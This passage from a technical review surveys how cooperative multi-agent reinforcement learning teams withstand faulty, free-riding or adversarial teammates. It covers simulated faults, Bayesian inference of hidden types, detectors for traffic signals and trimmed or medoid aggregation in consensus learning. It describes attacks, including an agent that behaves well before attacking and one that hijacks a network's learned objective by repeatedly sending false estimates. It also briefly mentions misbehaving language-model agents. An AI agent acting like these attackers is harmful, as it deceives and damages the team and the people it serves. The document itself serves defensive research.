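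4. The team learns from the reward $R$, and the Adversary from $-R$. The Switcher also receives $-R$, but it pays a cost $c$ for every step with a fault.

The cost makes the Switcher selective, as the warehouse example shows. Suppose the Switcher sees A's choice before deciding whether to make B push. If B pushes, the team loses 20 points when A lifts the crate, 4 when A moves small parts and none when A stays clear. With $c = 10$, the Switcher makes B push only when A lifts, so A learns to move small parts and earns 6. Without a cost, the Switcher would also make B push when A moves small parts, and A would do best to stay clear. With $c = 25$, the Switcher would never make B push, so A would keep lifting and learn nothing about faults.

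The right cost isn't always obvious, so a second version, MARTA-B, limits the number of malfunctions instead. The Switcher observes how many remain, so it can save them for the moments when they do the most damage. After training, the designers remove the Switcher and the Adversary, and the team runs as fast as before.

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and Switcher has a unique max-min value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it with probability 1. The proof requires a separate value estimate for every combination of state and actions. It also assumes that the total number of faults is finite and that the long-run statistics of the process don't change. A similar result holds when the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. The error is then at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best such approximation, or about 7 times for a discount factor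 $\gamma$ of 0.99.

Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees don't extend to the deep neural networks in their experiments. The proof analyses an update that also favours the team, because the sound agents choose their actions after the faulty agent's action is fixed. Robot A could then step aside exactly when B pushes. In a real team, both act at the same moment, and A may not anticipate the fault.

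### What MARTA gains

The table shows each team's average return while its agents malfunction. The chance that an agent malfunctions at a given step ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 across tests.

| | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic Junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| StarCraft, 3m | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
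| StarCraft, 2s3z | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

MARTA improved the average in every case, but with only three runs per method, some gains are uncertain. The 38% gain for VDN in Traffic Junction is convincing because the standard deviations were only 2.2 and 0.8 points. QMIX gained 6 points, but its results with MARTA had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and it learned more slowly with MARTA in this task. The trained Switcher concentrated faults at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave, where one bad move can disrupt the traffic behind it.

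The largest relative gains, about 115% for QMIX and 117% for VDN, came from the StarCraft task with three marines, where the ordinary teams earned very little. On the benchmark's usual scale, a won battle earns about 20 points, but a team can earn about half that while losing almost every battle. If that scale applies here, even the improved teams probably lost most of their battles. With eight marines, the gains were below 10%.

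Choosing faults selectively seems to matter. In the pursuit task, a team trained with the learned Switcher did much better than one whose teammates failed at random moments. In Traffic Junction, QMIX's performance dropped quickly as faults became more frequent during testing, while that of QMIX with MARTA stayed steady.

Mguni and colleagues also changed the pattern of faults between training and testing. When only one particular agent could fail, MARTA did about as well as EIR, a method in which agents hold Bayesian beliefs about their teammates. When any agent could fail at any step of the test, MARTA did better than EIR in all four environments. This shows some transfer to faults in different agents and at different steps, but the faults were still wrong actions. Earlier tests of trained teams showed that robustness to wrong actions is a poor predictor of robustness to false observations.

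The returns in the table all come from tests with malfunctions, so they don't show how much MARTA reduces a team's performance when every agent works properly. A team might get higher returns under faults but perform worse without them, as robot A does when it moves small parts.

### Free-riders

A teammate can also do damage by pursuing its own interest. For example, an operator might reprogram one traffic signal to minimize delay at its own junction. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies this problem in teams that try to share a resource fairly.

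Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of the resource is available, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimant gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ of it is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

When a free-rider claims the unit, a cooperative agent gets nothing by yielding but $(1-c)/2$ by claiming too, which is a quarter of a unit when $c = 0.5$. Claiming also cuts the free-rider's share from a whole unit to a quarter and wastes the remaining half. A team that always yields therefore loses everything to one free-rider. If its agents always claim instead, they waste half the resource even when nobody is free-riding.

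Savcı's agents see how much each agent has received and how often it has claimed, and they learn when to respond. They train in a league, where the program repeatedly trains a new exploiter against the current team, adds it to a pool, and trains the team against the whole pool.

The free-ride factor is the free-rider's share of the resource divided by its fair share. It is 1 in a fair division and 6 if one of six agents takes everything. The results for a range of $c$ were:

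| Training opponent | Test opponent | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always claims | Learned exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Pool of learned exploiters | Learned exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Pool of learned exploiters | Always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Training against adapting exploiters reduced the free-rider's advantage from roughly 2 to between 1.2 and 1.5. Two simpler ways of training with adapting opponents did about as well as a league at the two lowest values of $c$, so a league isn't essential. But the comparison with fixed opponents is somewhat uneven, because only the teams in the second row had trained with the kind of opponent they met in the test.

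The third row shows how much this matters. The learned exploiters had learned that the team would retaliate, so they claimed almost nothing for the first three-quarters of an episode. In the last quarter, when little time remained for retaliation, they claimed in about 65% of steps. Retaliation can't deter an agent that always claims, such as a malfunctioning controller stuck on "claim", so the third row is the better guide to faults.

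League training made the teams hardly any more wasteful when there was no free-rider, and they still delivered 97% to 100% of the resource. Unlike the protagonists in the factory, these agents could see what each teammate had done, so they didn't have to treat everyone as a threat.

A lone free-rider did the most harm. In teams trained with up to four free-riders, the factor at $c = 0.9$ was 1.60 for one free-rider, 1.05 for two and 1.00 for three. Savcı points out that more free-riders leave fewer cooperative agents to exploit. The measure also adds to the difference, because its maximum is 6 for one free-rider but only 2 for three.

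A single free-rider is also harder to detect in a larger team. When Savcı applied the policy trained with six agents to a team of 24 without further training, the factor for a lone exploiter at $c = 0.9$ rose to 8.8. The policy transferred well even to teams of 48 when the share of free-riders stayed at one in six.

With the same adversarial league training, three established fairness methods each either wasted much of the resource or remained easy to exploit once $c$ was above 0.3. Savcı concludes that the training objective matters as well as the opponents. But these methods also used different neural networks, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the network. At $c = 0.9$, Savcı's method had only a modest advantage. Against the worse of the two kinds of opponent, its factor was 3.93, compared with 4.07 to 4.76 for the others.

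### Robustness without an attacker in the team

Regularization methods don't put a hostile agent into the team. They add a penalty to the ordinary training objective that discourages fragile policies. ERNIE penalizes policies that react strongly to small changes in their inputs:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} D\bigl(\pi_i(o_i+\delta),\,\pi_i(o_i)\bigr)$$

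The term $D$ measures how much agent $i$'s choice of action changes when its observation $o_i$ shifts by $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$ in size. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much stability matters relative to reward. ERNIE still searches for the worst small shift, but it doesn't have to train an attacker that plans over a whole episode. A smooth policy should cope well with sensor noise, but the penalty doesn't directly protect against a teammate that stops, because the stopped teammate can change the other agents' observations by far more than $\epsilon$.

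Mutual-information regularization penalizes policies whose actions depend heavily on what the agent has observed, including its teammates' behaviour. The agent then tends to react less to its partners' moves, so a misbehaving partner has less influence over it. The interaction-breaking method also makes agents less dependent on each other, but by disrupting their contact during training.

This penalty also has a drawback, because some reactions are useful. Suppose robot B lifts nine times in ten and pushes otherwise, and A can see B's fault before acting. A earns 9.3 on average if it lifts with a working B and stays clear of a faulty one. If a strong penalty makes A choose the same action every time, its best choice is always to lift, which earns 8 on average. Too much regularization can therefore make an agent ignore a useful warning about a bad partner, which is a different problem from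 over-caution, where the agent avoids good partners.

Regularization is simpler to set up when designers can't predict how a teammate will fail. Training with simulated faults is more direct when designers know the likely failures, such as a car that stops at a junction. Comparing the two approaches requires tuning both equally carefully. In Li and colleagues' study of robustness and resilience, better training settings alone gave ERNIE teams a larger relative gain than MARTA achieved in most of its tests.

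## Can agents infer which teammate has failed and adapt to it?

Agents can learn to recognize a bad teammate from its behaviour and change how they work with it. In small simulated tasks, this works about as well as telling them which teammate is bad. But inference gives little protection before agents have evidence, or against an attacker that behaves well until an attack is worthwhile. In traffic-signal control, separate detectors find some kinds of bad signal much more reliably than others, and cutting off the signals they flag hasn't reliably improved traffic.

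### Hedging and updating

The warehouse robots from the previous section show what inference can add. Robot A can lift a heavy crate with robot B, move small parts alone or stay clear. Suppose one robot in ten is faulty. A sound B always lifts, and a faulty B always pushes the crate over. If A has to choose one action for both cases, it should lift. Lifting earns 10 with a sound B and −10 with a faulty one, an average of 8. Game theorists call this an *ex ante* choice because it depends only on the prior, the probability A assigns to B being faulty before seeing B act.

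An *ex interim* policy updates that probability as evidence comes in. Suppose A watches B drive past some shelves on the way to the crate. A faulty robot swerves at 60% of shelves and a sound one at 10%. If B swerves at the first shelf, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{swerve}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.06}{0.15} = 0.4.$$

At the second shelf, A uses 0.4 as the new prior. If B swerves again, the probability rises to 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Under the earlier thresholds of 25% and 75%, A should plan to lift at first, switch to small parts after one swerve, and stay clear after two.

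Two observations are still not much evidence. Only 36% of faulty robots swerve at both shelves, and if B swerves at just one, there is a 23% chance that it is faulty, so A still lifts. On average, A earns 8.4 if it decides after two shelves, compared with 8 if it decides before observing B and 9.3 if it knew B's condition.

### Hidden types

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, apply this idea to whole teams. They add a hidden type $\theta_i$ for each agent to the Dec-POMDP, with 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for an adversarial one. An episode then runs as follows:

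1. Chance or an attacker sets the types before the first step. The agents can't observe each other's types.
2. At each step, every agent's policy chooses an action.
3. If $\theta_i = 1$, an action from an adversarial policy $\hat\pi_i$ replaces agent $i$'s own. The attacker chooses at the same moment as the other agents, so it can't react to their current actions.
4. The team reward and the next state depend on the actions that the agents actually carry out.

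The two kinds of policy differ in the probabilities they use to weigh the types:

$$\text{ex ante: } \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Bigl[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Bigr] \qquad \text{ex interim: } \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Bigl[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Bigr]$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$, and $H$ is what an agent has observed and done so far. In both cases, the attacker does as much harm as it can.

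Li and colleagues look for an ex interim equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, the beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and the attacker can't do more harm by changing its policy. They prove that one exists if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite and the agents' policies don't change over time. The agents may have to choose some actions at random, because an attacker could exploit a predictable choice.

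Li and colleagues interpret earlier robust methods, including training with antagonists, as searches for an ex ante equilibrium. The difference between these methods and ones that use explicit beliefs about teammates may be smaller in practice than in the definitions, because a policy with memory that meets both good and bad teammates in training can learn to react to their behaviour without such beliefs.

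### What the theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against a worst-case attacker. With finitely many types, each with a prior above zero, Bayes' rule eventually puts all the weight on the true type. From then on, the ex interim policy maximizes the return for that type.

The result applies to a restricted setting:

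- At most one agent is adversarial in an episode, and its type doesn't change until the episode ends.
- Every agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and acts optimally on them.
- The team's policies stay fixed during the attack.

Li and colleagues regard several attackers and intermittent attacks as straightforward extensions, but they don't test either. Allowing more attackers would increase the number of possible combinations of types to consider, from 11 in a team of ten with at most one attacker to 176 with up to three.

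The proof also needs different types to behave differently, although Li and colleagues don't list this as a condition. If a bad agent acts exactly like a normal one, its actions provide no evidence of its type, so the belief never changes. The theorem also doesn't show how long the belief takes to settle, so it guarantees nothing for a short episode.

### Matrix game, foraging and StarCraft

An agent would need to know its teammates' policies, including the attacker's, to update its beliefs about their types exactly. Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, instead trains a neural network with memory to estimate the types from an agent's own history. The true types are available in the simulator, so the network can learn from labelled examples. The agent's policy takes this estimate as an extra input.

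Half of the training episodes have no attacker, and in the other half every agent is equally likely to be the attacker. The attacker learns alongside the team but gets more updates, so the team trains against a nearly worst-case attacker. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges, but the proof assumes there is a stable equilibrium that training can reach from any starting point.

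The method was tested in three environments. The last column shows its average advantage over the other methods across learned attackers, attackers trained against a different team, random actions and false observations.

| | Team | Best possible reward under attack | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix game | 2 agents, 100 rounds | 50 | 5.81% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 4 agents on a 12 × 12 grid | 1.0 | 5.88% |
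| StarCraft | 4 marines against 3 | 20 | 25.45% |

In the matrix game, the agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. An attacker that could predict its partner would spoil every round. If the partner chooses at random, half the rounds succeed whatever the attacker does, which is why the limit is 50. A good policy therefore has to coordinate with an ally and be unpredictable to an attacker.

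EIR-MAPPO came close to the best possible reward in all three environments against attackers trained to defeat it. It matched a version that was given the agents' true types, so better inference would have gained little in these tasks. Without an attacker, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

In StarCraft, one of the four marines is adversarial, so the other three must fight three enemies. In one replay, the adversarial marine drew two MADDPG-trained teammates away from the battle, leaving the third to face all three enemies. In another, it advanced as if to help an ex ante team, and two damaged teammates retreated, leaving a weaker one exposed. The EIR-MAPPO team concentrated its fire and moved a healthy marine forward to protect damaged ones.

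The test attackers learned against the finished team, including its belief network, so they could have learned to avoid detection if that had helped them. This makes the test better evidence than one with a fixed fault. But the attacker was present from the first step, and no team had more than four members, so the agents got evidence early and had few teammates to suspect.

The comparison also doesn't separate the value of beliefs from the value of memory. The ex ante version is the same algorithm without the belief network, and according to the listed settings, the policy networks have no memory in either version. Only the team with beliefs could use information from earlier steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

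EIR-MAPPO also coped with false observations, although it had trained only with wrong actions. Li and colleagues explain that false observations lead the affected agent to choose wrong actions. This is plausible for its teammates, who have to deal with wrong actions whatever their cause. But the earlier tests of trained teams found no such close link between the two, so it would be unwise to assume one in other tasks.

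EIR-MAPPO trains against attackers that always try to minimize the team reward, but a real attacker may have a different goal, such as clearing the road for its own vehicles. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) therefore allows for infinitely many attacker types, each with a different objective. It groups attack policies by how well a reference team performs against them, which reduces the types to a finite number. Kazari and Dán report that their method, BATPAL, outperformed earlier ones under a wide variety of attacks.

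### Before the belief settles

Good behaviour can make a later fault harder to recognize. If B passes five shelves without swerving, the probability that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.2%. A would then have to see three swerves in a row before it stopped planning to lift, whereas one would have been enough at the start. An attacker can exploit this by behaving well at first.

The delay is the same if B starts out sound and breaks down halfway through a task, because A's model assumes that B's type never changes. A better model would include a chance of new faults. If that chance is 1% at each shelf, A's estimate of the probability that B is faulty can't fall below 1%, and two swerves are enough. The drawback is that A can never completely rule out a fault in a sound partner.

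An attacker that hides by imitating a cooperative teammate also limits the harm it can do. If B helps to lift nine crates and pushes the tenth over, the team gets a reward of 9 × 10 − 10 = 80 when A always lifts, but only 30 when A stays clear every time. Cooperating with an imitator can therefore still be better than avoiding it, unless a single hostile act is catastrophic, such as driving into a junction when another car is crossing.

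### What can be guaranteed against a hidden attacker

In *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024) let an attacker corrupt any group of up to $k$ of the $n$ agents after training, rather than only one, and define an equilibrium that takes such attacks into account. They prove that this equilibrium exists even when the agents have different rewards, and report that their training method works in cooperative and mixed tasks. The existence proof doesn't guarantee that the team will perform well at the equilibrium or that its members can tell who is corrupted.

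*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies the further problem of learning while under attack. A central learner announces a planned action for every agent. The compromised agents, whose identities are fixed but unknown, see the plan and may replace their own actions. The learner sees its plan, the reward and the next state, but not the actions the agents actually took.

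Let $W(\pi_k)$ be the return that the policy in episode $k$ guarantees against the worst attack, $v^*$ the highest such guarantee for any policy, and $m_k$ the expected return against the attack that actually takes place. Sun and Wang split the learner's shortfall in security over $K$ episodes into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v^* - W(\pi_k)\bigr] = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[v^* - m_k\bigr] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[m_k - W(\pi_k)\bigr]$$

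The learner can reduce the first sum on the right by learning from its rewards. The second sum, the response gap, measures how much milder the actual attacks were than the worst possible ones, and the learner can't observe this gap.

A two-agent example shows why this matters. A sound agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, one of which is safe. Its partner is compromised, and the learner may even know this. The rewards are:

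| | Partner behaves | Partner attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 0 |

If the partner always behaves normally, the reward is always 1, and the learner never finds out which action is safe. Suppose it chooses action 0 with probability $q$. Its expected shortfall in security per episode is $1-q$ if action 0 is safe and $q$ if action 1 is safe. The two shortfalls add up to 1, so over 1,000 episodes the expected total is at least 500 in one of the two cases, whatever the learner does. A thousand perfect episodes therefore don't show that the policy is safe. Knowing which teammate is compromised doesn't help, because the learner still doesn't know what an attack would do.

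Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a guarantee. With $S$ states, $A$ joint actions and $H$ steps per episode, its expected shortfall in security is at most

$$\tilde{O}\bigl(H^2 S\sqrt{AK}\bigr) + \mathbb{E}[\text{response gap}],$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the attacker always does its worst, the response gap is zero, and the average shortfall per episode shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. It is therefore easier to learn a defence against an attacker that keeps attacking than against one that waits. The learner never needs to identify the compromised agents.

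This guarantee is far from practical use. It requires a central policy and a planning procedure for which Sun and Wang have no efficient algorithm. The bound is also very loose with their constants. For ten states, ten steps and two agents with two actions each, it falls below the largest possible shortfall only after more than 80 billion episodes. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so the bound's dependence on $K$ is more informative than this episode count.

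Sun and Wang also show that hiding plans from an attacker can help a team. Suppose the team gets a reward of 1 if a sound agent and a compromised one choose different actions, and 0 otherwise. An attacker that sees the plan can always match it, so the team gets 0. If the attacker must choose at the same time, the sound agent can choose at random and get the team 0.5 on average.

### A detector for traffic signals

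Operators can also leave the policy as it is and add a separate program that looks for bad agents. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, does this for traffic signals in SUMO. Each signal controls one junction and exchanges information with its neighbours under BayesG, an existing method that learns which links to use. The detector analyses a recorded run in four steps:

1. It sorts all the signals' observations into eight kinds of situation.
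2. For each signal, it builds a graph whose nodes are combinations of a situation and an action, with links for the transitions between them. A signal stuck on one phase has at most eight nodes, because it only ever takes one action.
3. It measures how far the signal's probabilities of using its communication links depart from 0.2, the value BayesG takes as its starting assumption. A probability of 0.2 adds nothing to this measure, while 0.9 adds 1.15.
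4. It turns the evidence into a suspicion score with an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random and rates a case as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

Version 1 averages a score for the graph with a score for the links. Version 2 puts all the evidence into one forest. Murimi tested both on grids of 25 and 100 signals, with 10%, 20% or 30% of them bad. The bad signals had inverted queue readings, noisy readings or a fixed phase, or they were all set to the same phase in a coordinated attack.

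The table shows the AUC, the probability that a bad signal gets a higher suspicion score than a sound one, averaged over the three proportions of bad signals. Guessing gives 0.5. The simple check looks only for statistically unusual observations.

| | Inverted readings | Noisy readings | Fixed phase | Coordinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 signals, version 1 | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
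| 25 signals, version 2 | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25 signals, simple check | 0.620 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.380 |
| 100 signals, version 1 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100 signals, version 2 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100 signals, simple check | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

Neither version is reliable across all attacks. In the large grid, Version 2 is good at finding signals with a fixed or coordinated phase, but the simple check beats both versions on inverted and noisy readings. Version 1 does best on inverted readings with 25 signals, but with 100 signals it does worse than guessing.

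Murimi also tried ranking the signals by reward. This ranking scored exactly 0.5 in every condition, as expected if all signals receive the same reward.

The detector is given the share of signals that are bad and flags that share. With 10 bad signals out of 100, version 2 correctly flagged an average of 7.6 under the fixed-phase attack and 7.8 under the coordinated one. Its remaining flags, 2.4 and 2.2 on average, were on the 90 sound signals, a false-alarm rate of under 3%. In the best results that Murimi highlights for the small grid, also with 10% bad signals, about half of the bad signals went undetected and about half of the flags were wrong.

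An operator wouldn't normally know the true share of faulty signals. A detector set to flag 10% of 100 signals would flag ten even if none were faulty. Murimi leaves the choice of a suitable threshold to future work.

### Did cutting the links help?

Once the program has flagged bad signals, it can cut their communication links with their neighbours without retraining the policy. Murimi tested this with 10% of the signals bad. It helped in some conditions but didn't meet the preset success criteria across all of them, and in one condition with noisy readings it made traffic significantly worse. Murimi therefore treats this response as preliminary and bases the paper's main claims on detection alone.

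The weak results probably have two causes. First, a signal that is stuck on red still blocks its junction after its neighbours cut their links to it. Second, if a signal is wrongly flagged, its neighbours lose accurate information about approaching traffic. Under noisy readings, the detector performs close to chance, so with 10% bad signals, up to nine out of ten flags would be wrong. These wrong flags could explain the harm, although the experiment doesn't test this.

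### The cost of excluding a sound agent

The warehouse example shows how accurate a detector has to be. Staying clear instead of lifting loses 7 points if B works and gains 13 if B is faulty. If these are A's only options, staying clear is better only when the probability that B is faulty is above 7/20, or 35%. If half of the robots a detector flags are faulty, staying clear of a flagged robot gains 3 points on average. If the detector flags robots at random and one in ten is faulty, staying clear loses 5 points on average.

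A policy that includes a belief can respond more gradually. At a probability of 40%, A can move small parts, which is better than lifting or staying clear. EIR-MAPPO also updates its beliefs at every step, whereas Murimi's detector needs a recorded run, so it can respond only after some damage has occurred.

However, a separate detector has the advantage that operators can add it to a team already in service, check its flags and send someone to repair the signal. EIR-MAPPO requires new training with simulated attackers, and nobody has shown that its inference works in a network of 100 signals. No experiment compares the two approaches on the same task.

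A study of language-model teams suggests that suspecting teammates can hurt a team's performance. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put language models into four-player teams in a version of the cooking game Overcooked and made one player misbehave. These agents talk to each other and did not learn the task by reinforcement learning, so the results may not carry over to routers or vehicles. Over 720 episodes, the teams eventually named nearly all the bad players, but they recovered only when the same message named the player and explained what was going wrong. Prompting the agents to identify the source of a problem helped with the hardest kind of bad player, but it lowered the performance of teams without a bad player by 37.5%.

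## How can agents that exchange information tolerate one that lies?

Agents can limit the damage from false information when they can compare several reports of the same quantity. This works best during learning, when neighbours exchange estimates that should eventually agree. Messages that agents send while acting are harder to check, because two honest agents may see different things and so report different things.

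A false message misleads its receivers only while they act on it, but a false estimate shared during learning can shape policies that the team keeps after the liar has gone. Some teams, such as Q-routers, face both problems at once because they learn from their neighbours' delivery estimates while they carry traffic.

### Learning by averaging

Consensus-based actor-critic learning needs no central trainer. Each agent receives a private reward, and the agents try to maximize the average of everyone's rewards. They all observe the full state and usually each other's actions, but not each other's rewards. Each agent therefore keeps its own estimates of the average reward and of future returns, and uses them to adjust its policy. It updates the estimates in three steps:

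1. It corrects the parameters of its estimates using its own private reward.
2. It sends the corrected parameters to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

Written as a formula, the third step is

$$v_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde v_j ,$$

where $\tilde v_j$ are the parameters that agent $j$ sends and the weights $c_{ij}$ add up to 1. Over many rounds, information about every agent's rewards spreads through the network, although nobody reveals them directly.

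If agents combine their estimates by plain averaging, a single liar can shift the result by any amount. Suppose four honest agents hold the estimates 10, 11, 12 and 13, which average 11.5. If a fifth agent sends 100, the average rises to 29.2. If it sends 1,000, the average rises to 209.2.

The liar can shift the other agents even further by repeating the lie. If it sends 100 every round and ignores what it receives, the four honest agents move to 29.2, then to 43.4, and after 20 rounds to about 99. Learning from their private rewards moves them back a little each round, but these corrections shrink as the learning rate falls, while the effect of averaging does not weaken.

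Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that a single adversarial agent can control what the whole network learns. Their adversary runs the same algorithm as the others but skips the averaging step. With linear estimates and exactly one adversary, all agents' estimates converge to values based only on the adversary's rewards. The team's policies then settle at a local optimum for the adversary's objective. Because the adversary can also change the rewards it learns from, it can choose which objective the network optimizes.

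They tested the attack with neural networks and five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, where each agent had to reach its own target without collisions. All five reached their targets after 200 training episodes without an adversary, but only the adversary did when one was present. The adversary's reward depended only on its own collisions and distance to its target, so the other agents learned little about reaching their targets.

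The attack does not require elaborate lies. An agent whose receiver has failed, but which keeps learning and sending, would behave the same way, so a malfunction could have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

### Discarding the extremes

A trimmed mean limits a liar's influence by discarding the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values before averaging. With the five numbers above and $F = 1$, the agents discard 100 and 10 and average 11, 12 and 13, which gives 12. The result would be the same if the fifth agent sent 1,000 instead of 100. Whatever it sends, the trimmed mean stays between 11 and 12.

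Designers have to choose in advance the largest number of liars, $F$, that they expect among any agent's neighbours. If $F$ is too small, some false values survive, and if it is too large, the agents throw away honest information. With five values and $F = 2$, for example, an agent keeps only the middle one.

Trimming is less reliable when the agents exchange several parameters that only make sense together. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three honest agents and one liar. The honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in situation 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in situation 1. They describe their average reward with two parameters, its value in situation 0 and its change from situation 0 to situation 1, which should be 2 and −4. The liar always sends 5 and −10. When the agents trimmed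 each parameter separately, they estimated an average reward above 3 in situation 0, higher than any honest agent receives there.

Their remedy uses the fact that all honest agents correct their parameters in the same direction at a given step. They differ only in the size of the correction, which depends on how far each agent's reward was from its prediction. The receiver can therefore turn a neighbour's parameters into a single number, the prediction error that would explain them:

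$$\epsilon_{ij} = \frac{f^\top(\tilde\lambda_j - \lambda_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the receiver's current parameters, $\tilde\lambda_j$ are the parameters it receives, $f$ describes the situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the honest agents hold the correct parameters, 2 and −4, and situation 0 occurs. Their prediction errors are −1, 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the liar's message implies an error of (5 − 2)/0.05 = 60, which is easy to recognize as extreme.

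Trimming still leaves a bias. The agent with an error of 0 discards 60 and −1 and averages the remaining 0 and 1, which gives 0.5 instead of the honest average of 0. Consistent with this, Figura and colleagues prove only that the honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum. The proof also assumes that the liars' policies eventually stop changing and that the network is densely enough linked.

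### Choosing the most central message

Another way to keep parameters together is to select one agent's whole set. The agent can select the medoid, which is the set with the smallest total distance to the others. If it has the sets (1, −4), (2, −4), (3, −4) and (5, −10) to choose from, the totals are 10.2, 8.7, 9.3 and 20.2. It selects (2, −4) and ignores the outlier, (5, −10).

*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues) also uses a soft medoid, which averages all the sets but gives central ones more weight. Each set's weight is proportional to $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is its total distance to the others and $T$ is a temperature. In this example, the outlier's weight is almost zero at $T = 1$ and about 10% at $T = 10$, compared with 25% in a plain average.

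They prove that the result stays bounded as long as healthy agents form a majority of each neighbourhood, counting the receiver itself. This guarantee is weak because a bounded estimate can still be badly wrong. If a lying agent reports values close to the honest ones, its report may even become the medoid.

In simulations with eight agents, the soft medoid earned the highest average reward on a running robot task, both without an attack and under two attacks. However, the researchers had designed one attack to defeat plain averaging and the other to defeat the median, so neither targeted the soft medoid. Four of the eight agents also had only one neighbour, so they had no majority to rely on when that neighbour's parameters differed from their own.

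Each agent learned in its own copy of the task, so it could harm the others only through what it sent. On a road or power grid, a bad agent can also do harm through its actions, and better averaging of estimates doesn't prevent this.

### How the network has to be linked

Agents that discard values can end up ignoring honest teammates. For example, suppose six agents form two triangles, with each agent also linked to its counterpart in the other triangle. The agents in one triangle hold the estimate 0, and those in the other hold 10. With $F = 1$, an agent at 0 receives 0, 0 and 10, and discards the 10. An agent at 10 discards the 0 in the same way. The triangles never agree, even though all six agents are honest and the network would stay connected if any two dropped out.

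A property called $r$-robustness rules this out. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside its group. Trimming methods such as that of Figura and colleagues require $(2F+1)$-robustness, which is 3-robustness for one liar. In the two triangles, every agent has only one neighbour outside its own triangle, so the network isn't even 2-robust.

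Five agents that are all linked to each other satisfy the condition. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside it. If two agents hold 0 and three hold 10, an agent at 0 discards one of the 10s but uses the other two, so its estimate moves to 5.

A fully linked network of $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust ($n/2$ rounded up). Removing links can't increase robustness, so a team needs at least $4F+1$ agents to meet the condition, which is 5 for one liar and 9 for two. Liars must therefore make up less than a quarter of the team, even if every agent can talk to every other.

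Checking the condition in a large network is difficult because the problem is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same fault model to groups of language models. Each model discards up to $F$ of its neighbours' answers that it rates worse than its own.

### Matching copies

Lee and Panagou remove the remaining bias in two 2026 papers, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (April) and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September), but only for attacks on the links between agents. Both papers assume that every agent is honest and follows the algorithm.

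Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which forward it to their own neighbours. A receiver gets several copies by different paths and accepts the estimate only if enough copies match exactly. In the Q-learning version, an attacker can corrupt up to $F$ links in each of the two rounds. A corrupted link can affect the agents at both ends, so the first round can give up to $2F$ agents a false value to forward. The second round can add $F$ more false copies, for a total of at most $3F$. An estimate with $3F+1$ matching copies must therefore be genuine.

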